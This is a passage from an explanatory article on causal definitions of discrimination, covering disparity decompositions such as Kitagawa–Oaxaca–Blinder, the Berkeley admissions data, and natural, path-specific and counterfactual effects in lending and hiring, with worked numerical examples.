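# Causal definitions of discrimination: separating explained from unexplained disparity in algorithmic decisions

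## Background: disparities, discrimination and causal diagrams

A causal definition of discrimination is a formal rule for judging whether a difference in outcomes between two groups counts as discrimination, based on what caused the difference. Group membership may have affected the decision directly, it may have affected something else that the decision-maker considered, or membership and the decision may only share a common cause. Statisticians, computer scientists and economists apply these definitions to lending, hiring, university admissions and criminal justice, where people make some decisions and algorithms make or recommend others.

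Suppose a mortgage lender's algorithm approves Black applicants less often than White applicants. Before concluding that the gap is discrimination, an investigator would need to know which facts about applicants the algorithm uses, whether the two groups differ in those facts, and where the differences come from. The investigator would also need to decide whether a lender may fairly count those differences against an applicant.

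Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined nearly nine million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White applicants. Every application had gone through an automated underwriting system, a program that scores credit risk and recommends for or against approval. Fair-lending rules bar these programs from using race, ethnicity or neighborhood. If lenders had followed the recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. The actual gap in denials shrank to 2 points when the economists compared applicants with the same recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loan sizes.

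Those 2 points are hard to interpret. The race-blind programs recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than against White applicants with the same recorded finances, so the records must omit some things that bear on risk, such as cash reserves. These omissions probably account for part of the 2 points. The larger, explained part of the gap may itself reflect discrimination. As Bhutta and colleagues point out, an applicant's credit score may be low because an employer discriminated against that person years earlier. A lender that treated all applicants with the same finances identically could still pass that discrimination on.

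### Protected attributes, disparities and the law

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids using as a basis for a decision. For US lenders, protected attributes include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

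Write X for the protected attribute, with x1 for the disadvantaged group and x0 for the advantaged one, and Y for the decision. The observed disparity is the raw gap in decision rates:

P(Y | x1) − P(Y | x0)

Here P(Y | x1) is the share of the disadvantaged group that receives the decision. In the mortgage data, approval rates of 82 and 92 percent give an observed disparity of −10 percentage points. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, call this quantity the total variation. It includes everything that makes the two rates differ. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes racial gaps in five areas of American life but, for that reason, does not infer discrimination from any of them. In 2002, for example, unemployment was 10.3 percent among Black workers and 5.1 percent among White workers. The report treats figures like these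 as a reason to look for discrimination.

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision-maker treats someone less favorably because of a protected attribute, as when a lender requires a higher credit score from Black applicants than from White applicants. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that does not refer to the attribute still harms a protected group and lacks a sufficiently compelling justification, such as business necessity. The National Research Council gives the example of an employer that rejects everyone with an arrest record and so hires fewer people from disadvantaged racial groups, although the policy has little legitimate benefit for the employer.

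The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the federal employment and housing statutes, but the CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize them. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers are challenging the CFPB's position in court (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

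The two forms can be hard for an outsider to tell apart. Zhang and Bareinboim discuss redlining, in which banks or insurers deny service at different rates in different districts. The rule uses only addresses, but an address can serve as a proxy for race where districts differ sharply in racial makeup. An investigator who has only the approval rates cannot tell whether the lender looked at race, at addresses, or at something else that varies with both. To distinguish these cases, the investigator has to specify which factors influence which others.

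### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Zhang and Bareinboim use a diagram with four variables for a legal dispute over religious discrimination in hiring. X is an applicant's religious belief, with believers as the disadvantaged group, and Y is the hiring decision. Z is education, which in this imagined society makes people less religious. W is where the applicant lives, and believers tend to settle near religious institutions. Three kinds of path connect X with Y.

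| Route | Arrows | How it could produce a gap in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | X → Y | The company rejects believers for their belief |
| Through a mediator | X → W → Y | Believers live in certain areas, and the company avoids applicants from those areas |
| Through a confounder | X ← Z → Y | Educated people are less often believers, and the company prefers educated people |

A confounder is a factor that affects the decision and is associated with group membership but not caused by it. A mediator is a factor through which membership affects the decision. The direct route passes through no measured mediator, so if nobody had recorded where applicants live, any effect that runs through location would count as part of the direct route.

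In the example, the company hires on education alone, so the entire disparity arises through the path X ← Z → Y. Changing an applicant's religion, and letting any effects of that change follow, would not change any hiring decision. A court could not determine this from the hiring rates alone.

The analysis depends heavily on where the analyst places each variable in the diagram. Location is a mediator in the hiring example, but *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022), which adopts the same four-part template, mentions zip code as a possible confounder. Location is a mediator if people's religion or race influences where they live, and a confounder if it is associated with group membership but not influenced by it. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone which is right, because the four-variable diagram, as Zhang and Bareinboim note, is compatible with any pattern of association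 among X, Z, W and Y, so the choice requires knowledge of the setting.

Most of the assumptions in a causal diagram lie in the arrows that the analyst leaves out. An arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y, as Plečko and Bareinboim explain, while a missing arrow rules that effect out. An analyst who omits a two-headed arrow between two variables assumes that they share no unrecorded cause. According to *Causal Humility* (2026), causal analysis lets people ask sharper questions about fairness than statistical comparison does, but the answers depend more heavily on whether the model is valid.

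### Structural causal models and potential outcomes

A causal diagram shows which variables may influence which others, but not how or how strongly. A structural causal model specifies this by defining each variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved noise, and by giving a probability distribution for the noise.

Plečko and Bareinboim build a small model of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where a well-known set of records from the 1970s shows men's admission rate 14 percentage points above women's. Let x1 stand for women and x0 for men. W is 1 for applicants to a science department and 0 for applicants to arts and humanities, and Y is 1 for admission. The noise terms, U_W and U_Y, are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, which stand for an applicant's own inclination toward science and the impression the applicant makes at interview. The model then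 has two rules:

- W = 1 if U_W is below 0.7 for a man, or below 0.5 for a woman.
- Y = 1 if U_Y is below 0.1 + 0.7W, for men and women alike.

Seventy percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science, and the rest apply to arts and humanities. Science admits 80 percent of its applicants, while arts and humanities admits 10 percent. Men's overall admission rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and women's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The observed disparity (women's rate minus men's) is −14 percentage points, although the admission rule does not use sex.

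If a committee instead ignored departments and admitted 59 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the disparity would again be −14 points, but all of it would be direct. In general, if being a man directly adds α to the chance of admission and adds λ to the chance of choosing science, and choosing science adds β to the chance of admission, then men's lead is α + λβ. The first version has α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7; the second has α = 0.14 and β = 0. The university cannot tell the two versions apart from the overall gap, however many applicants it has on file. It can do so from records of department choice, provided that the diagram is right and no unrecorded factor influences both department choice and the chance of admission.

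A potential outcome is the decision a person would have received under another value of X. In a structural causal model, we compute it by keeping the person's noise terms fixed, setting X to the chosen value, and re-evaluating the functions. Suppose a woman has U_W = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5. She applies to arts and humanities, because 0.6 is above the women's threshold of 0.5, and the department rejects her, because 0.5 is above 0.1. With X set to "man" and the noise unchanged, she chooses science (0.6 is below 0.7) and is admitted (0.5 is below 0.8). Her two potential outcomes differ even though the committee did not consider her sex. Whether she has suffered discrimination depends on how one judges the influence of sex on the choice of department, which Plečko and Bareinboim attribute in this model to "various societal pressures".

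Outside a model of this kind, nobody observes both potential outcomes for the same person. Some scholars also doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to a person if their race or sex had been different, because they deny that such attributes can be causes.

### Colliders

Comparing only people who are alike in as many recorded characteristics as possible can be misleading if any of those characteristics is a collider. A collider is a common effect of two variables, so a causal diagram has an arrow from each of them to the collider. Conditioning on a collider, which means comparing only cases with the same value of it, can create an association between its causes where none existed before.

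*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. In it, ear infections and throat infections each affect one person in ten, independently of each other, and everyone with either infection, and nobody else, goes to the clinic. In the general population, a doctor learns nothing about a person's throat from finding healthy ears. In the waiting room, a patient with healthy ears must have a throat infection, whereas only one in ten of the patients with an ear infection also has a throat infection. This association arises only because the doctor is looking at people who came to the clinic. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts this kind of bias, which comes from including a collider (here, clinic attendance), with the bias that comes from omitting a confounder.

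Credit scores can raise the same problem in a study of lending. Suppose that past discrimination lowers Black applicants' scores, that family wealth raises everyone's, and that the lender sees signs of wealth that are missing from the researcher's data. Even if the two groups were equally wealthy, Black applicants with a score of 700 would tend to have more family wealth than White applicants with the same score, because something must have offset the discrimination. If wealth also helps applicants get approved, comparing applicants with equal scores will make the lender look fairer than it is. The credit score is both a mediator between race and approval and a collider between race and wealth, so the usual step of holding it fixed blocks the path from race to approval through the score but opens a path through family wealth.

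### Measuring the routes and judging them

Every method for dividing up a disparity requires an empirical estimate of how much of the gap arises through each causal path, which researchers can obtain by combining data with causal assumptions. It also requires a separate normative judgment about which paths are acceptable, which no amount of data can settle.

Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, illustrates the difference with test questions. Two groups of students may answer an item correctly at different rates because they differ in the ability the test is supposed to measure, or because the item is harder for one group at equal ability. Suk counts the route through ability as permissible and the direct route from group to answer as unfair. She adds that this classification depends on a correct diagram and on judgments about what the test measures and how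 people intend to use it. A university choosing students might accept the route through ability, while an education ministry looking for schools that serve their pupils poorly could draw the same diagram and regard that route as the problem.

The same disagreement applies to the mortgage figures. Bhutta and colleagues study only disparate treatment by lenders. They conclude that stricter enforcement of fair-lending law could do little to narrow the gap, because most of it arises through differences in credit scores and other measures of risk. A reader who thinks credit scores reflect earlier discrimination could accept every number in the study and still object to the gap. The National Research Council describes a longer causal chain, in which discrimination by real estate agents leads to segregated neighborhoods, which affect the quality of schools and eventually people's earnings. A court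 can hold the agents liable for discriminating in the housing market, but it has no means of assigning blame for the lost earnings. The panel still wanted social scientists to measure those later effects.

Some causal definitions settle the normative question in advance, for instance by ruling out any effect of the protected attribute on the decision. Others treat the routes from the attribute to the decision separately, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) observes that these definitions leave institutions to decide which routes are admissible. That institution may be the lender, employer or university whose decisions are being examined.

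## Statistical decompositions: dividing a gap without a causal model

The oldest methods for splitting a gap between two groups into explained and unexplained parts need only the make-up of each group and the average outcomes of people with given characteristics. They do not use a causal diagram.

### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two death rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because residents of the same age die more often there. Kitagawa's method assigns part of the difference to each. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, neither of whom knew of Kitagawa's paper, applied the same idea to wages. Oaxaca interpreted one of the two parts as the effect of discrimination against women.

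The formula is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no decision such as university admission. Let W be the program an applicant chooses, and state the gap as the advantaged group's lead, which is the observed disparity with its sign reversed:

P(Y | x0) − P(Y | x1) = Σ [P(w | x0) − P(w | x1)] × P(Y | x0, w) + Σ P(w | x1) × [P(Y | x0, w) − P(Y | x1, w)]

Both sums run over the programs. The first is the explained part, the gap that the groups' different choices of program would produce if everyone faced the advantaged group's admission rates. The second is the unexplained part, which comes from differences in admission rates between the groups within each program. The calculation uses no causal assumptions, so it is the same whether W is a mediator or a confounder.

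Oaxaca and Blinder fitted a separate wage regression to each group. Suppose men earn $20 an hour plus $1 for each year of experience, and women earn $18 plus $0.80 for each year. Men average 12 years of experience and women 10, so average pay is $32 for men and $26 for women. The men's two extra years explain $2 of the $6 gap when each year is valued at the men's rate of $1. The other $4 is unexplained. Of that, $2 comes from the difference in starting pay, and $2 comes from women earning 20 cents less for each of their 10 years of experience.

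*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method. The two give identical answers when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are all categories, and the analyst fits the regressions by ordinary least squares. Kitagawa's method has the advantage of requiring only published rates, not individual records.

### Explanatory attributes

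Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, applied this kind of arithmetic to classifiers, programs that learn from past decisions to sort new cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject". Earlier methods for making classifiers fair equalized the acceptance rates of two groups, but the three researchers argued that part of the difference in rates may have an acceptable explanation. In a standard set of census records, for example, women worked 36 hours a week on average and men 42. A program that assigned both sexes the same average salary would pay women more than men for the same hours.

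Their solution relies on an explanatory attribute, a characteristic that is associated with group membership and also gives objective information about the decision. The law or a domain expert has to name it. A classifier then meets the standard of conditional non-discrimination if it accepts both groups at the same rate among people with the same value of the explanatory attribute:

P(Y | x0, w) = P(Y | x1, w) = r(w)

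Here r(w) is the rate that an unbiased decision-maker would have used, which the analyst has to estimate. Equal treatment within each category is not enough to remove discrimination. If a university had discriminated against women, and most applicants to medicine were women, a classifier could learn to treat the sexes alike within medicine but keep medicine's acceptance rate too low.

The paper illustrates the calculation with an imaginary university that receives 1,000 applications from each sex.

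| Program | Women applying | Men applying | Women's acceptance rate | Men's acceptance rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 200 | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Computer science | 200 | 800 | 35% | 45% | 40% |

The university accepts 41 percent of men and 19 percent of women, a gap of 22 points. The explained part is the gap that would remain if each program accepted men and women at the average of their two rates. Men's acceptance rate would then be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36 percent, and women's would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 percent. Choice of program therefore explains 12 points, and the remaining 10 are what Žliobaitė and colleagues call "bad discrimination". Kitagawa's two-part formula also averages the two groups' rates and would give the same answer.

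They justify the average with a model of a biased admissions officer who scores each applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts an equal penalty for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. If men and women within a program are equally capable, the bonus raises men's acceptance rate by about as much as the penalty lowers women's, so the fair rate lies roughly halfway between the two observed rates.

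Using each program's actual overall rate as the standard instead (17 percent in medicine and 43 percent in computer science) would treat some of the bias against women as a feature of the program. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and the university marks women down. With these overall rates, choice of program would explain 15.6 points of the gap and leave only 6.4 unexplained.

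The result also depends on which attribute the expert names. In the census records, where the outcome is high or low income, race explains almost none of the gap between men and women. The "relationship" field explains much of it, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely encodes a person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues doubt that relationship is a good explanation but leave the question to lawyers. They consider working hours and age more reasonable.

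An analyst can combine several explanatory attributes by treating each combination of values as its own category. With enough attributes, however, hardly any two people share a category, so the analyst has almost nobody to compare and will find no discrimination. The paper's remedy is to group broadly similar people into a modest number of clusters.

### The choice of reference rates

In the example above, men's rates and women's rates both give an explained part of 12 points, but only because men's advantage is 10 points in each program. If computer science accepted 55 percent of men instead of 45 percent and everything else stayed the same, the university would accept 49 percent of men and 19 percent of women, a gap of 30 points.

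| Reference rates | Medicine | Computer science | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 25% | 55% | 18 points | 12 points |
| Women's | 15% | 35% | 12 points | 18 points |
| Average | 20% | 45% | 15 points | 15 points |

The arithmetic in each row is correct. In the first row, women's overall acceptance rate would rise 12 points, from 19 to 31 percent, if they kept their choice of programs and the university accepted them at men's rates. These are the unexplained points. In the second row, the unexplained part is the 18 points men would lose if the university accepted them at women's rates. Men would lose more than women would gain because most men apply to computer science, where the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is larger.

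Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version that gives the disputed amount its own term. Here it would assign 12 points to choice of program, 12 to acceptance rates and 6 to the interaction between them. This shows how much of the gap is ambiguous, but someone still has to decide whether the 6 points count as discrimination.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found that the choice of reference can reverse a conclusion. In one group they studied, 816 intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in age, blood pressure and other measurements at admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap, a statistically significant amount. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered men's relative death rate by 0.7 points.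 The second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

They repeated the exercise on 139 overlapping subsets of the patients. With linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets, but in only 2 of those did either of the conflicting estimates differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. More flexible models did worse. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. In US labor-force data, where the groups differed by race, sex or country of birth, linear regression produced reversals in 35 of 217 income comparisons, 11 of them significant.

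More data will not necessarily settle whether the unexplained part of a gap favors a group, because the answer can depend on which group's regression slope is used. Quintero and colleagues construct an example with known regression lines and no sampling error, in which one group's average blood pressure is 2.4 units lower than another's. The lower-pressure group has a lower average body mass index, which explains 2.0 units of the gap using that group's slope and 2.8 using the other group's. The unexplained part is 0.4 units in the lower-pressure group's favor with the first slope and 0.4 against it with the second. In a study of pay, a reversal like this could turn apparent discrimination against women into apparent discrimination against men.

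Averaging the two estimates can hide the conflict between them, because large estimates with opposite signs may average to almost zero. The paper recommends always reporting both.

### Berkeley admissions in 1973

The best-known example of a gap that seems to disappear under this kind of analysis is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In fall 1973 the university admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell reported no significant difference between the sexes once they compared applicants to the same department (recounted in Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. Bickel and his colleagues found no pattern of discrimination by admissions committees and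 attributed the overall gap to influences on women earlier in life.

Most later discussions use only the six largest departments, where the raw gap is wider, with 44 percent of men and 30 percent of women admitted. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, averaged each sex's departmental admission rates, weighting each department by its total number of applicants of both sexes. The gap then reversed, with averages of 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

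The result also depends on the choice of reference. If we weight departments by the number of women who applied to each, men's and women's admission rates are practically equal, at about 30 percent. If we weight them by the number of men who applied, the women's rate is about 7 points higher. Most of that gap comes from one department, which had 825 male and 108 female applicants and admitted 62 percent of the men and 82 percent of the women. None of these calculations shows an overall disadvantage for women within departments, but they differ on whether women had an advantage.

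The statistician William Kruskal raised a more basic objection in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977: some unrecorded factor might influence both which department a person applies to and their chance of admission. Kruskal's example was state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skills. Department choice would then be a collider, so men and women who applied to the same department could differ in the hidden factor even if men and women in general did not. If the women who applied to engineering were better prepared on average than the men, equal admission rates in engineering would be a sign of discrimination against women.

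Bhadane and colleagues ask what the Berkeley records can show if such factors may exist. They assume that none of these hidden factors is associated with sex among applicants as a whole. A department that ignores sex would make the same decision about a person whether they were a man or a woman. The share of people it would accept and the share it would reject add up to 100 percent, so the share of all male applicants who chose that department and got in, plus the share of all female applicants who chose it and did not, cannot exceed 100 percent. The same limit applies with the sexes swapped. A department that exceeded either limit would have to be using sex in its decisions.

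The Berkeley data satisfy the rule, and the paper concludes that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from these records. The test was almost bound to end this way, because none of the six departments drew applications from more than a third of either sex. The two shares could therefore never have added up to more than two-thirds, even in a department that admitted every man and rejected every woman. Anyone who takes Kruskal's objection seriously would need information about the applicants, such as their grades or test scores, to judge whether the decisions were fair.

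### What each part can contain

The unexplained part is a residual, the gap left after the analyst has accounted for the recorded characteristics. *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026), a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, defines it as including the contribution of unobserved factors. Some of those factors may be legitimate grounds for a decision, such as the cash reserves missing from the mortgage records. Leaving them out causes omitted-variable bias, which can make discrimination look larger than it is, or smaller if the disadvantaged group is better qualified in unrecorded ways.

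Even when employers really do reward a characteristic less in one group than in another, they may not be the source of the difference. Suppose a state runs worse schools for Black children than for White children. Black pupils will then learn less in each year of school, and employers who pay strictly for skill will pay Black workers less for each recorded year of education. A wage decomposition would put this difference in the unexplained part, where it would look like discrimination by employers, although the discrimination took place in the school system.

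The explained part can also contain discrimination. In the medicine and computer science example, suppose that computer science staff had discouraged women from applying. The university's records would be the same, and the formula would still count 12 points as explained. Žliobaitė and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all the unfairness in past decisions is direct discrimination by sex, with none hidden in other attributes. When that assumption is false, adjusting for the attribute leaves some of the discrimination out of the estimate, an error known as included-variable bias.

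Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, say that education, for example, may justify different recruitment rates for men and women. Whether it does depends on the job and on why the men have more education. Oaxaca, in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, similarly asks whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant to pay. A regression that includes job title, for instance, will count the pay gap between managers and assistants as explained, even at a company that refuses to promote women.

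A decomposition also cannot predict what would happen to a gap if someone removed the difference in one characteristic. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* that analysts typically treat all the characteristics alike, without checking whether the list includes the common causes of a particular characteristic and the outcome, or wrongly includes the characteristic's own effects. Causal decomposition analysis adds those checks and an explicit choice of which differences are fair. In the wage example, experience "explains" $2 of the gap, but giving women two more years of work would raise their pay by $2 only if experience causes higher pay and employers reward women's extra years as they reward men's.

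## Theory I: discrimination defined as a total, direct or path-specific effect

Causal definitions of discrimination differ in which causal paths from group membership to the decision count as discriminatory, so the same employer can be found to discriminate under one definition but not under another.

A hypothetical company hires for many kinds of job, some of which require a license. Every applicant starts with a 20 percent chance of getting a job. Holding the license adds 30 percentage points to that chance, living in a postcode the company favors adds 20, and belonging to group x1 subtracts 5. In group x0, 60 percent of applicants hold the license and 50 percent live in a favored postcode, compared with 40 and 30 percent in group x1. Group membership causes both differences, and there are no confounders.

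| Route | Calculation | Effect of belonging to x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Fixed penalty | −5 points |
| Through the license | −20 points × 0.3 | −6 points |
| Through the postcode | −20 points × 0.2 | −4 points |
| All routes | Sum | −15 points |

The company hires 48 percent of applicants from x0 and 33 percent from x1.

### The total effect and the effect on the treated

Write Y(x1) and Y(x0) for a person's potential outcomes as a member of x1 and of x0. The total effect is

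P(Y(x1)) − P(Y(x0))

The total effect is how much the hiring rate would change if everyone belonged to x1 instead of x0 and all the consequences of membership followed. If discrimination means this effect, the company discriminates by 15 points, including the 6 that arise because fewer members of x1 hold a license.

The total effect equals the observed disparity here only because there are no confounders. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give an example in which the two have opposite signs. Some US states forbid discrimination against people with past convictions, so let x1 stand for having a conviction. In hypothetical hiring records, an employer hires 6 percent of men with a conviction and 20 percent of men without one, compared with 1 percent of women with a conviction and 5 percent of women without one. A conviction therefore hurts both sexes. But 99 percent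 of the people with convictions are men, whom the employer prefers, and 99 percent of the people without convictions are women. The employer therefore hires 5.95 percent of people with convictions and 5.15 percent of people without, and appears to slightly favor those with convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5 and 12.5 percent, so the total effect is −9 percentage points.

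The effect on the treated is the same comparison for one group only. The name comes from medicine, where researchers ask how much a treatment changed things for the patients who took it. For the disadvantaged group it is

P(Y(x1) | x1) − P(Y(x0) | x1)

In the conviction example this is −13.9 points, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and men lose more points from one. People without convictions would lose only 4.1 points on average if they acquired one. The first number is the relevant one for a complaint about harm already done to a group. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) instead uses measures of how members of x0 would fare as members of x1. At the company with the license, all these versions equal −15, because membership has the same average effect on both groups.

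### Direct effects and the nested counterfactual

In a 1996 employment case, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) interprets this as a question about the direct effect. Such a case does not concern how group membership influences qualifications.

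One way to keep everything else the same is to give everyone the same value w of the mediators. The result is the controlled direct effect:

P(Y(x1, w)) − P(Y(x0, w))

At our company, the controlled direct effect is −5 points for every license status and postcode. Suppose a second company hires 10 percent of unlicensed applicants from each group, but 50 percent of licensed applicants from x0 and 40 percent from x1. Its controlled direct effect is −10 points with a license and zero without one, so there is no single answer to how much the company discriminates.

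Pearl's natural direct effect avoids having to choose a value. Each person keeps the mediators that he or she would have had as a member of x0:

P(Y(x1, W(x0))) − P(Y(x0))

The nested counterfactual Y(x1, W(x0)) is the decision under x1, with W as it would have been under x0. To compute it for one applicant at the first company, suppose that chance enters through three random numbers between 0 and 1, as in the Berkeley model. A person holds the license if their first number is below their group's share of license holders. The second number determines the postcode in the same way, and the company hires anyone whose third number is below their chance of getting a job. This applicant's three numbers are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.68.

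1. Set group membership to x0 and work out the mediators. The applicant holds the license (0.5 is below 0.6) and lives in a favored postcode (0.2 is below 0.5).
2. Keep those two facts and set membership to x1 in the hiring rule alone. The applicant's chance is 20 − 5 + 30 + 20 = 65 percent.
3. Apply the third number. The company rejects the applicant, because 0.68 is above 0.65.

As an ordinary member of x0, the applicant would have had a 70 percent chance and got the job. They missed out solely because of the direct penalty. If the third number had been 0.5, the applicant would have got the job in step 3 but not as an ordinary member of x1, because they would have had no license and only a 35 percent chance. The loss would then be due to the missing license.

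The nested counterfactual hiring rate, averaged over all applicants, is 15 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 43 percent, so the natural direct effect is 43 − 48 = −5 points. At the second company it is −6 points, because the 10-point penalty applies to the 60 percent of x0 who hold a license.

Pearl interprets the natural direct effect as the change in men's hiring if employers were told to treat men's applications as though women had sent them. This nested counterfactual can't be observed for any real person because it combines one group's license with the other group's treatment, and estimating its average takes more assumptions than estimating a total effect. Nabi and Shpitser give an example where such a counterfactual has a physical meaning. With a nicotine patch, a researcher can expose someone to a smoker's nicotine without the smoke.

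### Indirect effects

The natural indirect effect does the reverse. People keep the treatment given to x0 but receive the mediators they would have had as members of x1:

P(Y(x0, W(x1))) − P(Y(x0))

At the first company, the indirect effect is 38 − 48 = −10 points. It has no controlled version, because fixing the mediators leaves the direct route open, and no variable can be fixed to close it. Pearl does give it a practical use. If a law stopped employers from learning applicants' sex, any remaining preference for one sex would be indirect, and a legislator could estimate its size in advance.

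Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not always in other models. At the second company, the natural direct effect is −6, the natural indirect effect is −8 and the total effect is −12. The direct effect is −6 because it applies the penalty to x0's large share of license holders. A smaller share of x1 holds licenses, so fewer of its members are exposed to the penalty. By Pearl's general rule, the total effect of moving from x0 to x1 equals the direct effect of that move minus the indirect effect of the reverse move. The reverse indirect effect here is 6, so the total is −6 − 6 = −12.

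This gives the Kitagawa decomposition a causal reading. If W is a mediator and no hidden factor connects X, W and Y, the explained part is the negative of the natural indirect effect of moving from x0 to x1, and the unexplained part is the natural direct effect of moving from x1 to x0. For the second company, the two parts are 8 and 4 points. The disagreement over reference rates is therefore about which group's members we imagine switching.

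### Path-specific effects

A natural indirect effect lumps together the license and the postcode, which many people would judge differently. A path-specific effect separates them. Along the chosen routes, everything responds as if the person belonged to x1, and along the other routes as if the person belonged to x0. Let W1 be the license and W2 the postcode. If only the license is an acceptable route, the unfair effect is

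P(Y(x1, W1(x0), W2(x1))) − P(Y(x0))

The first term is 15 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 39 percent, so the unfair effect is 39 − 48 = −9 percentage points. In a linear model, the effect along a route is the product of the effects at each step, and the effects of several routes add up.

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as a path-specific effect along "disallowed" causal pathways, which someone who knows the field has to identify. In their example, an agency hires construction workers, and an applicant's sex may affect hiring directly, through the number of children they have, or through a test of physical strength. Nabi and Shpitser accept only the route through the strength test, and would not accept that route for accountants. Later work on training fair models, such as *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), uses the same measure.

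Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, link path-specific effects to legal categories. In their loan example, race can affect approval directly, through income, or through zip code. The direct effect is direct discrimination. The effect through "redlining attributes", such as zip code, which a lender cannot justify using, is indirect discrimination. The effect through income is explainable. They find discrimination when either the direct or the indirect effect exceeds a threshold, and give 5 percentage points as the threshold in British sex-discrimination legislation of 1975.

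That test detects no discrimination at our company. The direct effect is exactly 5 points and the postcode effect is 4, so neither exceeds the threshold, although together they put group x1 at a 9-point disadvantage. An employer could pass the test by spreading a large disadvantage over several paths. Testing the combined effect would prevent this.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Judging every path separately takes a lot of work when a diagram has dozens of variables. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes labeling variables instead, and describes two attitudes an analyst might take.

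A skeptic regards every route from the protected attribute to the decision as "unresolved discrimination" unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is one that group membership influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. If the license is the only resolving variable, our company's decisions show unresolved discrimination through both the direct route and the postcode.

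A benevolent analyst accepts every route except those through a proxy, a variable that group membership affects and that should not influence the decision. Typical candidates are names and languages spoken at home. A decision rule has no proxy discrimination if changing the proxy's value, and letting that change affect the variables that depend on it, would not change the distribution of decisions. If postcode is the proxy, our company's rule fails this test because moving an applicant to a favored postcode adds 20 points. But the analyst will miss the direct penalty unless they also name the proxy that the company uses to recognize members of x1.

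Hiding a proxy from an algorithm may not be enough to remove its influence. Suppose living in a favored postcode raises an applicant's score on an aptitude test by 4 points, perhaps because the schools are better. An algorithm that uses only the test score will still favor people from that postcode. It can avoid this by using the postcode to subtract 4 points from their scores. In general, if the proxy P adds βP to a feature W, the algorithm should use W − βP.

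Removing unresolved discrimination requires a similar correction, but here the algorithm needs the protected attribute itself as an input. Kilbertus and colleagues find that without it, the algorithm may have to discard a feature, along with any influence that reached the feature through a resolving variable. This is a problem for lenders whose programs are not allowed to use race.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, no statistical comparison of groups, features, outcomes and predictions can always reveal unresolved discrimination. They construct two processes that generate identical data. In one, group membership affects a resolving variable, and the most accurate predictor uses only that variable. In the other, group membership affects the outcome directly, and the most accurate predictor combines membership with a second feature. The two predictors' scores have the same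 statistical relationship to the data, but only the second predictor discriminates.

### Counterfactual fairness

All the effects so far are averages over a group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, make a stricter demand, that a decision be the same in the actual world and in one where the individual belonged to another group. For applicants with group x and features w, the condition is

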